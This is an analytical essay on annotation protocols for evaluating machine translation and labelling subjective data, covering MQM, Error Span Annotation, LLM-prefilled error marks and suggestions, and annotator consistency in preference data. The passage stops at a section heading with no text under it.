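The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems and has people judge the translations. It has used two protocols in which annotators mark the errors in each segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, trained experts highlight each error, classify it (as a mistranslation, say, or a grammar mistake) and call it major or minor. They don't give the segment a score. A formula works one out from their marks, usually

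score = −5 × (number of major errors) − (number of minor errors).

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) criticise this formula in *Error Span Annotation*. If a text doubles in length but its error rate stays the same, its penalty still doubles. A single mistake can also count twice. When one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for putting something in, the mistake affected two separate words, and the annotator marked both.

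In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a proposed alternative to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark errors as major or minor but don't classify them by type, then score the segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make it easier to take them into account in the score. ESA doesn't require experts trained in MQM's categories, and annotators took about 30% less time per segment than with MQM.

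Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 sets of English-to-German translations, 12 from machines and one from a human translator. They could compare four groups of annotators on the same segments:

| Protocol | Annotators | Marks per segment |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | Eight bilingual speakers | 0.45 |
| ESA | Ten translators | 1.00 |
| MQM | Ten experienced MQM annotators | 0.53 |
| MQM | WMT's own annotators | 3.37 |

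The choice of annotators seems to have mattered more than the choice of protocol. WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as the other MQM group. The two groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the annotators.

### Starting from GPT-4's marks

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave annotators the same translations with errors already marked by GEMBA, a program that prompts the language model GPT-4 to list a translation's errors. Annotators could delete marks, move them, change their severity or add new ones. They then scored each segment without seeing a score from the model.

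The researchers wanted GEMBA to mark too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false mark takes less work than searching for a missed error. They hired 21 professional translators and ran the evaluation twice with different people. About 30% of the annotators repeated their work two months later.

For every 100 segments, the researchers included 12 checks in which they had replaced part of a translation with random words. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Each annotator also saw the undamaged version. The random words had no mark from GPT-4, so an annotator who looked only at the existing marks would miss them.

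Agreement in the table is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two annotators rank the segments in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. To measure agreement on marks, the researchers scored each annotator's marks with the MQM formula.

| | ESA | ESA with GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators on scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement between annotators on marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
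| Annotators' agreement with themselves on scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Annotators' agreement with themselves on marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translation got more marks than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged translation got a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

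All four measures of agreement rose. Repeating the work two months later did not guard against copying, because annotators saw the same marks both times.

The number of marks more than tripled, to slightly more than the 1.51 per segment that GPT-4 had supplied. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes this as an increase in recall, the share of real errors that annotators find. The count alone doesn't establish that, because some of the new marks may be false. But WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, so the unaided annotators had probably missed plenty of real errors.

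The planted errors give better evidence. Annotators who were given GPT-4's marks found 71% of these errors, and those without them found 56%, even though none of the marks pointed to the planted errors. This counts against the worry that people given a machine's marks stop reading the rest of the translation. But a planted error like "squirrels" is noticeable even to someone who ignores the original, so the result is weak evidence about how well annotators catch subtle changes of meaning.

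With GPT-4's marks, however, annotators scored the damaged translation below the original only 76% of the time, down from 86% with ordinary ESA. This is arguably the most important of the three checks, since WMT ranks systems by their ESA scores. Zouhar and colleagues summarise the checks with overall pass rates of 65% for ordinary ESA and 69% with GPT-4's marks. Those figures match the averages of the three checks, so the fall in the score check doesn't show in them.

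GPT-4's marks may have made the damage less noticeable when annotators chose a score. In these checks, undamaged translations had 0.85 marks on average without GPT-4's help and 2.19 with it. One more mark may matter less to an annotator who already sees two. At twelve checks per 100 segments, each run had roughly 320 checks. If they were independent, the change in marks would be about four standard errors and the change in scores about three, so chance in which checks were chosen is unlikely to explain either.

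A difference between the annotators could explain some of the gap in both marks and planted errors. The unaided figures come from the eight bilingual speakers in the earlier ESA experiment, while professional translators worked with GPT-4's marks. In the earlier experiment, unaided translators marked more than twice as many errors as the bilingual speakers.

The baseline for agreement may have a similar problem, because Kocmi and colleagues measured it between the bilingual speakers and the translators, who probably agree less with each other than two groups of translators would. If Zouhar and colleagues used the same comparison, as their other unaided figures suggest, they overstated how much GPT-4's marks raised agreement. Drawing annotators from one pool and randomly deciding who saw the marks would have been a cleaner test.

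Annotators spent 10% less time per segment, a modest saving. The researchers emphasise the larger drop in time per mark, from 71 to 31 seconds, but that drop is largely because GPT-4 supplied so many of the marks.

### Did GPT-4's marks influence the scores?

Zouhar and colleagues accept that pre-filled marks inflate agreement on marks. If every annotator had left GPT-4's marks unchanged, agreement would have been perfect. But they argue that the scores are free of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough thought, because annotators chose the scores themselves.

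People can choose a score themselves and still be anchored, or pulled towards a suggestion they saw first. In ESA, annotators mark errors before they score a segment so that the marks will influence the score. If GPT-4 supplies the marks, its mistakes can affect the score too. Average scores fell by about five points with GPT-4's marks, and the researchers suggest that this was because the marks drew attention to the translation's faults. They also think agreement on scores rose because everyone had seen the same marks.

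Annotators made about as many changes to GPT-4's marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. That is evidence against growing complacency, but they might have been too trusting from the start. They kept 84% of GPT-4's marks in documents just before a planted error and 73% in documents just after one, when they had seen GPT-4 miss something obvious. The marks had presumably not become less accurate, so annotators were either too trusting before or too suspicious afterwards.

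If GPT-4's marks are accurate, their influence on annotators should make the scores more accurate. Agreement rose from 0.376 to 0.533, but we can't tell from that rise whether the scores became more accurate, as a simple model shows.

Suppose each unaided score is the translation's true quality plus an independent random error. Suppose also that the Spearman figures can be treated as ordinary correlations and that the scores have a variance of 1. Quality then accounts for 0.376 of the variance and random error for 0.624. The correlation between an annotator's scores and true quality is √0.376 = 0.61.

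GPT-4's marks might reduce annotators' random errors. If the variance of these errors falls to 0.329, agreement becomes 0.376/(0.376 + 0.329) = 0.533. Or the marks might push all annotators' scores up or down together, in ways unrelated to quality. If this adds a shared variance of 0.336, agreement becomes (0.376 + 0.336)/(1 + 0.336), which is also 0.533.

| | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with true quality |
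|---|---|---|
| No marks from GPT-4 | 0.376 | 0.61 |
| Marks reduce random errors | 0.533 | 0.73 |
| Marks push scores in the same wrong direction | 0.533 | 0.53 |

A comparison with independent annotators suggests that GPT-4's error marks did more than push scores in the wrong direction. WMT's MQM annotators had judged the same translations without seeing the marks. The correlation between ESA scores and MQM scores rose from about 0.24 when ESA annotators worked without the marks to about 0.29 when they had them. In the model's last row, the correlation would have fallen.

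This is the best evidence that pre-filling improved the scores, but it isn't conclusive. The change of annotators may again have helped, since the unaided translators in the earlier experiment matched WMT's MQM scores slightly better than the bilingual speakers did. Zouhar and colleagues also can't rule out that GPT-4 had been trained on the WMT data. When they averaged scores to compare whole translation systems, ESA matched WMT's results about equally well with and without GPT-4's marks.

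A more worrying result is that annotators given GPT-4's marks ranked GPT-4-5shot first, a translation system that uses GPT-4 itself. GEMBA also ranked it first, whereas WMT's MQM annotators had ranked the human translation clearly ahead of all the machine systems. GPT-4 may overlook errors in its own translations, which would then reach annotators with too few marks. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest using two different language models to generate the marks. Measuring how much the marks contributed to the ranking would also require knowing where the same annotators would have ranked GPT-4-5shot without them.

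Agreement can't reveal this kind of bias, because all the annotators see the same marks. The researchers' other main measure of quality can't reveal it either. That measure is how often a small sample of segments ranks two systems in the same order as the full data, and a program that always gave GPT-4's translations the highest score would rank them first in every sample. With samples of ten segments, the order matched 81.9% of the time for ordinary ESA, 84.4% for ESA with GPT-4's marks, and 85.7% for GEMBA's own marks with no human involved. The researchers justify this measure with a proof that assumes the annotations don't favour any particular system, but GPT-4's first place casts doubt on that assumption.

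A team could test the claim about scores directly by randomly assigning annotators to see the same translation with no marks, with accurate marks or with an added false mark. A lower score with the false mark would show that supplied marks can influence scores. The test would be especially informative if it also checked whether the score stays low even when annotators delete the false mark.

### Revising earlier marks

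Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) designed their experiment in *MQM Re-Annotation* to avoid counting copied marks as agreement. Professional translators with regular MQM experience revised existing marks on WMT news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German.

Three annotators first marked each document alone. Then one revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from automatic systems, including GEMBA. None of the annotators knew where the marks they revised had come from.

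Annotators who revised another person's marks kept 62% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 67% for English–German. If annotator 2 revises annotator 3's marks, the result will therefore closely resemble annotator 3's originals even if annotator 2 barely looked at the text, and comparing the two would exaggerate agreement. Riley and colleagues instead compared annotator 2's revision of annotator 3's marks with annotator 1's revision of their own marks. They call these groups disjoint because no annotator contributed to both.

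Zouhar and colleagues' two runs also used different people, but everyone started from the same GPT-4 error marks. Groups need separate sources for their marks as well as separate members.

Riley and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Character F1 is 1 when annotators mark exactly the same characters and 0 when their marks never overlap, with half credit where they disagree only about severity. Ranking agreement is how often annotators' scores match on whether one translation of a segment is better than, worse than or equal to another. Each cell below has two figures because annotator 1 can be compared with either of the other two.

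| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1, neither side revised | 0.306 and 0.322 | 0.324 and 0.348 |
| Character F1, both sides revised | 0.359 and 0.372 | 0.394 and 0.384 |
| Ranking agreement, neither side revised | 0.526 and 0.536 | 0.572 and 0.576 |
| Ranking agreement, both sides revised | 0.566 and 0.573 | 0.659 and 0.646 |

Agreement rose in every comparison. Annotators also added many more marks than they deleted, even when revising their own work, which suggests they had missed errors the first time.

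Some of the rise in character F1 could be due to chance, however. If two annotators each mark 10% of the characters at random, their F1 will be about 0.10, and if each marks 13%, it will be about 0.13. Revision increased the number of marks by roughly 20% to 35%, so annotators would have overlapped more often even if they had placed the new marks at random. The rise in ranking agreement is harder to explain this way.

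Revised marks also take two rounds of work, so it would be fairer to compare them with two people's separate marks combined.

Riley and colleagues tested whether annotators who started from automatic marks came closer to the human-only revisions than those who started from nothing. These revisions came from different people and contained no automatic marks, so a closer match could not result merely from both copying the same source.

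For English–German, annotators who started from automatic marks agreed more closely. Character F1 rose from 0.384 to 0.401 in one comparison and from 0.368 to 0.428 in the other, while ranking agreement rose from 0.598 to 0.632 and from 0.579 to 0.630, respectively. The evidence for Chinese–English was weaker. In one comparison, character F1 stayed at 0.337 and ranking agreement barely moved, from 0.528 to 0.530. In the other, character F1 rose from 0.332 to 0.375 and ranking agreement from 0.530 to 0.552. Starting from automatic marks reduced annotation time by only 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

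This is stronger evidence for pre-filled marks than the rise in agreement that Zouhar and colleagues found. It still isn't conclusive, because Google had trained the second automatic system on WMT's MQM annotations from 2020 to 2022. If MQM annotators share certain habits, the system may have learned them, and its marks would then bring annotators closer to the reference without making their annotations more accurate.

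The experienced MQM annotators were also much less satisfied with automatic marks than the annotators in the GPT-4 experiment. They added about twice as many marks as the automatic systems had supplied, whereas Zouhar and colleagues' annotators finished with only 8% more marks than GPT-4 had supplied. Zouhar and colleagues' annotators added few marks to segments that GPT-4 had left unmarked. The researchers took this as confirmation that GPT-4 missed little, but the annotators may have missed the same errors.

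### False marks that annotators kept

Riley and colleagues also planted false marks. For one document per language pair, they marked one or two words in every segment of every translation as a major error in a random category. They picked words that none of the three original annotators had marked, and mixed the false marks with real ones from the annotator who had found the most errors.

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
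|---|---|---|
| Annotators deleted the false mark | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Annotators changed it | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Annotators left it unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected annotators to leave almost none of the false marks unchanged. A few people account for many of the false marks left unchanged, including one English–German annotator who left 78.8% of them. The median annotator left 8.8% for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German.

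More plausible marks would probably have fooled people more often. A random word labelled as a major error in a random category should be easy to reject, whereas a language model may mark an unusual but correct word choice as an error and generate a believable explanation. However, all three original annotators may have missed a real error in some of the chosen words.

False marks matter most when one system gets more of them than another. Suppose two translation systems are equally good, but an automatic marker puts 20 more false major marks per 100 segments on the first system's output. If annotators leave 24.8% of these unchanged, the first system will score 0.20 × 0.248 × 5 ≈ 0.25 points lower per segment. If they all left 78.8% unchanged, as one annotator did, it would score about 0.8 points lower. They would also agree more often, because they would be keeping the same false marks.

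Zouhar and colleagues planted errors and left them unmarked, while Riley and colleagues added error marks where the translation had no error. A team considering pre-filling needs both tests, just as it needs both hit rates and false-alarm rates when it plants bugs in code.

Checking individual annotators is also worthwhile, because an average of 24.8% would not reveal that someone keeps four-fifths of the false marks. Such an annotator needs more training or different work.

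### What disjoint groups can rule out

Riley and colleagues compared groups with no members in common, so the higher agreement between revised human marks can't come from annotators copying one another's work. It could still come from a bias shared by the whole pool. In the earlier model of a shared cue, two annotators who never meet still agree on every pair where both follow the cue.

Professional translators might, for instance, tend to mark free translations as errors even when they preserve the meaning. On a first pass, each translator would mark some of these and overlook others. On a second pass, they would mark more of them, so separate groups of translators would agree more often while making more false marks. Agreement and the number of marks would also rise if the second pass helped translators find real mistranslations.

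Annotators from another company or with different training might expose such a bias. The fourfold comparison in the ESA experiment shows how much annotator pools can differ, even when they use the same protocol. But comparing pools won't always show which is right. WMT's annotators marked more than six times as many errors as the other MQM group, perhaps because they were more careful, or perhaps because they objected to harmless choices of style.

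Planted mistranslations would help distinguish these possibilities. A team could change a date, reverse a negation or swap two people's names, so that the sentence still reads well but no longer matches the original. It could also include free translations that several experts have confirmed as correct. If revision helps annotators mark more of the changed sentences without marking more of the correct ones, higher agreement probably reflects better judgement.

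### Later evidence from WMT

More recent work suggests that automatic marks are still a poor starting point for some errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared four language models with human annotators on WMT's 2023 data. For major errors, leaving character-level precision aside, the overlap between human annotators' marks had an F1 of 0.45. The overlap between the models' marks and the humans' was fairly close, at 0.31 to 0.43. For minor errors, the F1 was 0.33 between human annotators but only 0.12 to 0.17 between models and humans.

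 These figures count two marks as a match if they overlap by even one character.

Good translation systems make few major errors, so minor ones increasingly decide which system ranks higher. If automatic marks miss these, annotators who rely on the marks will have the least help with the closest comparisons. Human annotations are not a very reliable reference either, since annotators often disagree about minor errors.

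WMT's own tests also found weaknesses in automatic marking. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) lists accurate error detection as a persistent challenge, along with the balance between missed errors and false marks. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best automatic systems in that task reached a character F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. These results describe the marks before annotators edit them, so they don't show how much annotators would improve the marks or how many mistakes would remain.

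WMT's large evaluations have not settled that question. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the human-judged language pairs, and MQM for those two. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned instead to have annotators compare several translations at once, which it describes as one of the year's largest changes.

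In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared showing annotators three translations side by side with showing them one at a time, using ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations. With three, the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, and time per segment fell by 31%. The researchers concluded that the annotations were both better and cheaper.

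The evidence that the annotations improved is weaker than it looks. The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated systems shrank from 22.4 to 18.7 points. When scores bunch together, annotators will score more alike even if they are no better at telling good translations from bad ones. Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, and agreed with themselves no more closely than before. Small samples of the data reproduced the full ranking only slightly better.

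The researchers did check whether other translations on the screen influenced the scores. They compared scores for the same system's translation when it appeared beside stronger and weaker ones, and found that stronger translations lowered its score by about half a point on average. Varying the pre-filled marks in a similar comparison would show how much they change annotators' scores.

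## Suggested labels and strict guidelines in subjective tasks

In translation, people can check a disputed error mark against the original text. They have no source text to check when deciding whether a social media post is hateful or which of two good answers is better, and careful readers may still disagree. A protocol change that increases agreement on these tasks might reduce mistakes, or it might only keep annotators' opinions out of the labels, which is an improvement for some uses of the labels but not others.

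### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company needs these labels if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, which a researcher needs when studying what different people find hateful.

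To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

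| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

People in the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and both groups tended to be divided over the same posts. So raising agreement took detailed guidelines, not just a request for objectivity. The gain in agreement would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

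For a company with a policy to enforce, this is real progress, because whether it removes a post should not depend on which reviewer sees it. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can fix either problem.

In a survey of opinion, the same change would erase what the researcher wanted to measure. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A single label for each item would hide that people disagree more about one than the other. For example, if 30% of people find one post hateful and 2% find another hateful, a majority vote of five people would usually label both "not hateful".

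Small panels have a similar problem even if the team keeps every label. Three randomly chosen annotators will include nobody from a 20% minority about half the time. One project that Röttger and colleagues describe collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 posts.

Even when a company does want one rule, agreement can't show that annotators apply the right one. They might all go by a list of slurs, and miss threats that contain none and flag people who quote abuse they have received. Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement, so we can't know from their experiment how often the 20 people with detailed guidelines applied them correctly. To find out, someone who knows the policy well would have to check a sample of the posts.

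Annotators may also share a bias that the guidelines don't address. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, which would make the labels easier for an expert to check. If two annotators label a post hateful, but one cites the rule on slurs and the other cites the rule on threats, they may have agreed by luck.

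### When annotators see a model's labels

A company that writes detailed guidelines chooses a view and puts it in writing, so others can criticise it. Suggestions from a language model can also draw annotators towards a single view, even though nobody has decided that it is the right one.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators labelled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Mistrust or skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". Annotators chose every label that applied, and five people labelled each quote under each protocol.

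A control group saw no suggestions. The other annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three formats: a list below the quote, the same list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators applied.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions, range across formats |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five applied the label | 40% | 81–87% |
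| At least four applied it | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five applied it | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Annotators followed the suggestions to a similar degree in all three formats, so telling them that the labels came from AI did little to reduce the suggestions' influence. All five annotators were most likely to apply a label when the form had highlighted it.

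The suggestions saved no time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Some of the extra seconds may have come from a further task, since annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were. Annotators with suggestions reported that they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. A team that surveyed its annotators would therefore get favorable answers about the new protocol, whether or not the labels had improved.

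Majority voting can magnify the influence of suggestions. Suppose each annotator would apply a certain label 40% of the time without help. If the model suggests the label, each annotator accepts it without thought half the time and otherwise decides as before, so each applies it 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). A majority of five will then apply it 84% of the time, up from 32% without the suggestion. This is close to the change Schroeder and colleagues found, even though the annotators in this example still judge for themselves half the time.

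The researchers then scored GPT-4 as if the majority labels were correct, using F1, the measure of overlap from the translation experiments. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. On "Health education and support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the annotators' labels had changed. The average F1 of Llama, a model from Meta, similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions.

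A team that used assisted labels as its gold set would thus greatly overestimate the model's performance, which is one reason for experts to label gold items before they see anyone else's answers. Assisted labels could also mislead people who want to learn from the conversations. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

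### Did the suggestions make the labels worse?

The annotators may have been right to accept many of the suggestions. With 20 labels to consider, people easily overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Perhaps 19 people really did describe basing their decision on data. Alternatively, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest, GPT-4 may use some labels in a different sense than people do, and the annotators may have adopted that sense.

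The experiment can't settle this because its only reference was the majority vote of unaided crowdworkers. The community workers who wrote the labels had also applied them to quotes from the conversations. Their choices would make a better reference, since they know what they meant by "Health education and support". If the assisted annotators came closer to those choices than the unaided ones, the suggestions probably helped.

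Another test would use the labels on which GPT-4 and Llama disagree. If suggestions mainly remind people of what they missed, annotators who saw GPT-4's labels and annotators who saw Llama's should reach similar conclusions about these, but if people mainly copy, each group will follow its own model. The average scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because the two models matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, and at that level both groups could have moved towards the same right answers or each towards its own model's mistakes.

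A team could also mix in false suggestions, much as Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in translations. In a subjective task, the false suggestions would have to be labels that nobody could reasonably defend.

Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check whether annotators understood the task. Across all groups, annotators failed 11.6% of these, and suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. The researchers describe this as basic assurance that annotators did not rely on the suggestions so heavily that they stopped understanding the task.

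Answering these questions correctly gives only very basic assurance, because of how the researchers chose them. They had 15 people label some New York quotes without help, then picked four quote-label pairs on which 13 or 14 of them agreed. Someone who isn't reading, or who has badly misunderstood the labels, could fail such a question. But suggestions influence people most on quotes that divide them, and the researchers left those quotes out of the questions.

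Relying on the model could improve an annotator's results on these questions. If 93% of annotators would choose the right label on their own, but half of all annotators simply accept the model's correct suggestion, the pass rate would rise to about 97%. The questions would reveal this reliance only if the model's suggestion were wrong. To learn about the quotes that divide people, a team could have annotators choose labels before they see any suggestions, then let them revise. An expert could judge a sample of the changes without knowing which label came first.

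### Experts and suggested topics

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found signs in *The LLM Effect* that specialists, like crowdworkers, follow suggested labels, though Schroeder and colleagues later suggested that specialists might resist them better. In Choi and Akter's study, four experts in international policy assigned topics to each paragraph of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's topics already filled in.

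The average kappa between an expert and GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The change varied a great deal between experts. One expert's kappa went from 0.60 to 0.62 and another's from 0.29 to 0.84, though these figures also reflect differences between the interviews.

Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the overall difference, but their test wrongly treats paragraphs labelled by the same expert as independent. All four experts matched GPT-4 more closely when they saw its topics, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if suggestions had no effect. The much larger experiment with crowdworkers makes this result more convincing.

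The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. Crowdworkers in the other experiment became slower, perhaps because they had an extra question to answer for each short quote. We can't tell from these changes in speed whether people were still judging the text carefully, since an expert who accepts a suggested topic at a glance saves time whether or not the topic is right.

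The same study shows that suggestions can leave topics out. Before anyone assigned topics, the experts had to decide what the topics should be. Two started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and mostly merged or deleted items instead of adding their own. Their joint list had 12 topics. The two who worked without suggestions produced a joint list of 27.

All four then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these altogether, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended although it came up in only about 6% of the text. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might have agreed sooner and never noticed that this topic was absent. Annotators could then have assigned the remaining topics with perfect agreement, and the agreement figures would not have shown that anything was missing.

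### Are annotators' answers really preferences?

Preserving a range of opinions is worthwhile only if the labels express opinions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question quite differently from one survey to the next. He concluded that some had no real opinion and answered just to cooperate. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

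*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the preference data used to train chatbots has the same problem. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Other people may have weak preferences that depend on what they notice at the time. One person gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time.

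These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how common the problem is. The wider counts also need caution, because the chatbot's answer was the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings that the researchers first found in PRISM. In the rest, people may simply have preferred one answer to the other.

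Their second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), whose annotators scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent but worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two differed by more than 30 points. Equivalence is a matter of judgement, though, and a single researcher judged it. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65. The wording may have swayed annotators, or they may have thought one request was worse.

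People in this dataset also seem to disagree for a reason. *PluriHarms* reports that a model predicted people's scores significantly better when it adapted to the individual than when it relied on a consensus. If disagreement were pure noise, knowing who gave the score would not help. Some of the improvement could come from learning that certain people score everything high, but even that is a stable difference between people.

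### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Removing annotators to reduce label noise can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

That figure comes from simulated panels of five people, and the paper's appendix gives it in a different form. The appendix reports 17 flipped verdicts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't give the total number of requests. Some verdicts would flip after any change of panel, because people are closely divided on some requests. Removing half the annotators at random would show how many flips to expect without selecting for consistency.

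The consistency measure is a bigger problem. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than having people score the same request twice. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by how much that person's scores varied across randomly chosen requests. A low ratio counted as consistent.

But requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose half the requests in a dataset concern weapons and half concern office work. Half the weapons requests are innocent questions about history, and the rest ask how to build a bomb. One annotator scores by topic, giving every weapons request 90 and every office request 10. Another reads each request and gives 90 only to those about building a bomb.

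| | Goes by the topic | Reads each request |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the weapons theme | 0 | 1,600 |
| Variance across all requests | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Ratio | 0 | 1.33 |
| Average harm score | 50 | 30 |

By this measure, the annotator who uses the topic as a surface cue is perfectly consistent, while the careful annotator is less consistent than chance. A team that filtered annotators by the ratio would keep the first and drop the careful one.

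The example also matches the direction of Ghafouri and colleagues' result, in which the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that unstable annotators are too permissive, but people who judge requests by their topic would produce the same pattern by scoring innocent questions as harmful. An expert could test which explanation is right by checking the requests on which the two halves disagree. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

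### Asking the same person twice

A more direct measure is test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small example in which participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

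These people were judging answers to their own questions, so no one knew better than they did which answer they preferred. They were more consistent when they had called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%), but there were so few comparisons that the difference could be due to chance.

Test-retest consistency helps to distinguish disagreement from noise. Suppose each person has a preferred answer for every pair but sometimes picks the other one by accident, independently each time. Let C be how often people agree with themselves. Two people who prefer the same answer will then agree at the rate C, just as one person would with two tries. Two people who prefer different answers will agree only when one of them slips, which happens at the rate 1 − C. If t is the share of pairs on which two people truly prefer the same answer, their agreement is

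A = tC + (1 − t)(1 − C),

which gives

t = (A + C − 1)/(2C − 1).

The table applies this to three invented projects with the same agreement between annotators.

| Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself | Pairs on which two people truly prefer the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 78% |
| 60% | 90% | 63% |

In the first project, annotators mostly want the same thing but choose carelessly or can barely tell the answers apart. Clearer instructions or more time might help. In the third project, annotators have clear but different preferences, so a protocol that raised agreement to 90% would probably be suppressing real preferences.

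By the same formula, agreement can rise without anyone's preferences changing. In the second project, if a clearer question raised self-agreement from 68% to 80%, agreement between annotators would rise from 60% to about 67%. That is an improvement for labels meant to record opinion.

High consistency doesn't prove that a label is valid, however, since people can rely on the same surface cue both times. They can also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may always take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a test-retest check while answering different questions. Asking annotators what they think the word means would reveal more.

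Annotators may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If they see the same suggestion both times, as in the translation experiment with GPT-4's error marks, they may follow it twice. A team that wants to know whether suggestions have changed what annotators think should leave the suggestions out of the second round.

Low consistency between two sessions does not always mean that an annotator was careless. A person may want a short answer on a busy day and a detailed one at the weekend, or may learn something between sessions. Discarding their labels would bias the dataset towards easy choices and firmly held opinions.

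Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating about 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15–20 repeats per person. This adds little work and gives a useful average for a large group, but it is less reliable for judging individuals. A team that dismissed everyone who scored 65% or lower on 20 repeated items would, by chance, lose about 9% of the annotators whose true consistency is 80%.

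## Reward models trained on labels from three protocols

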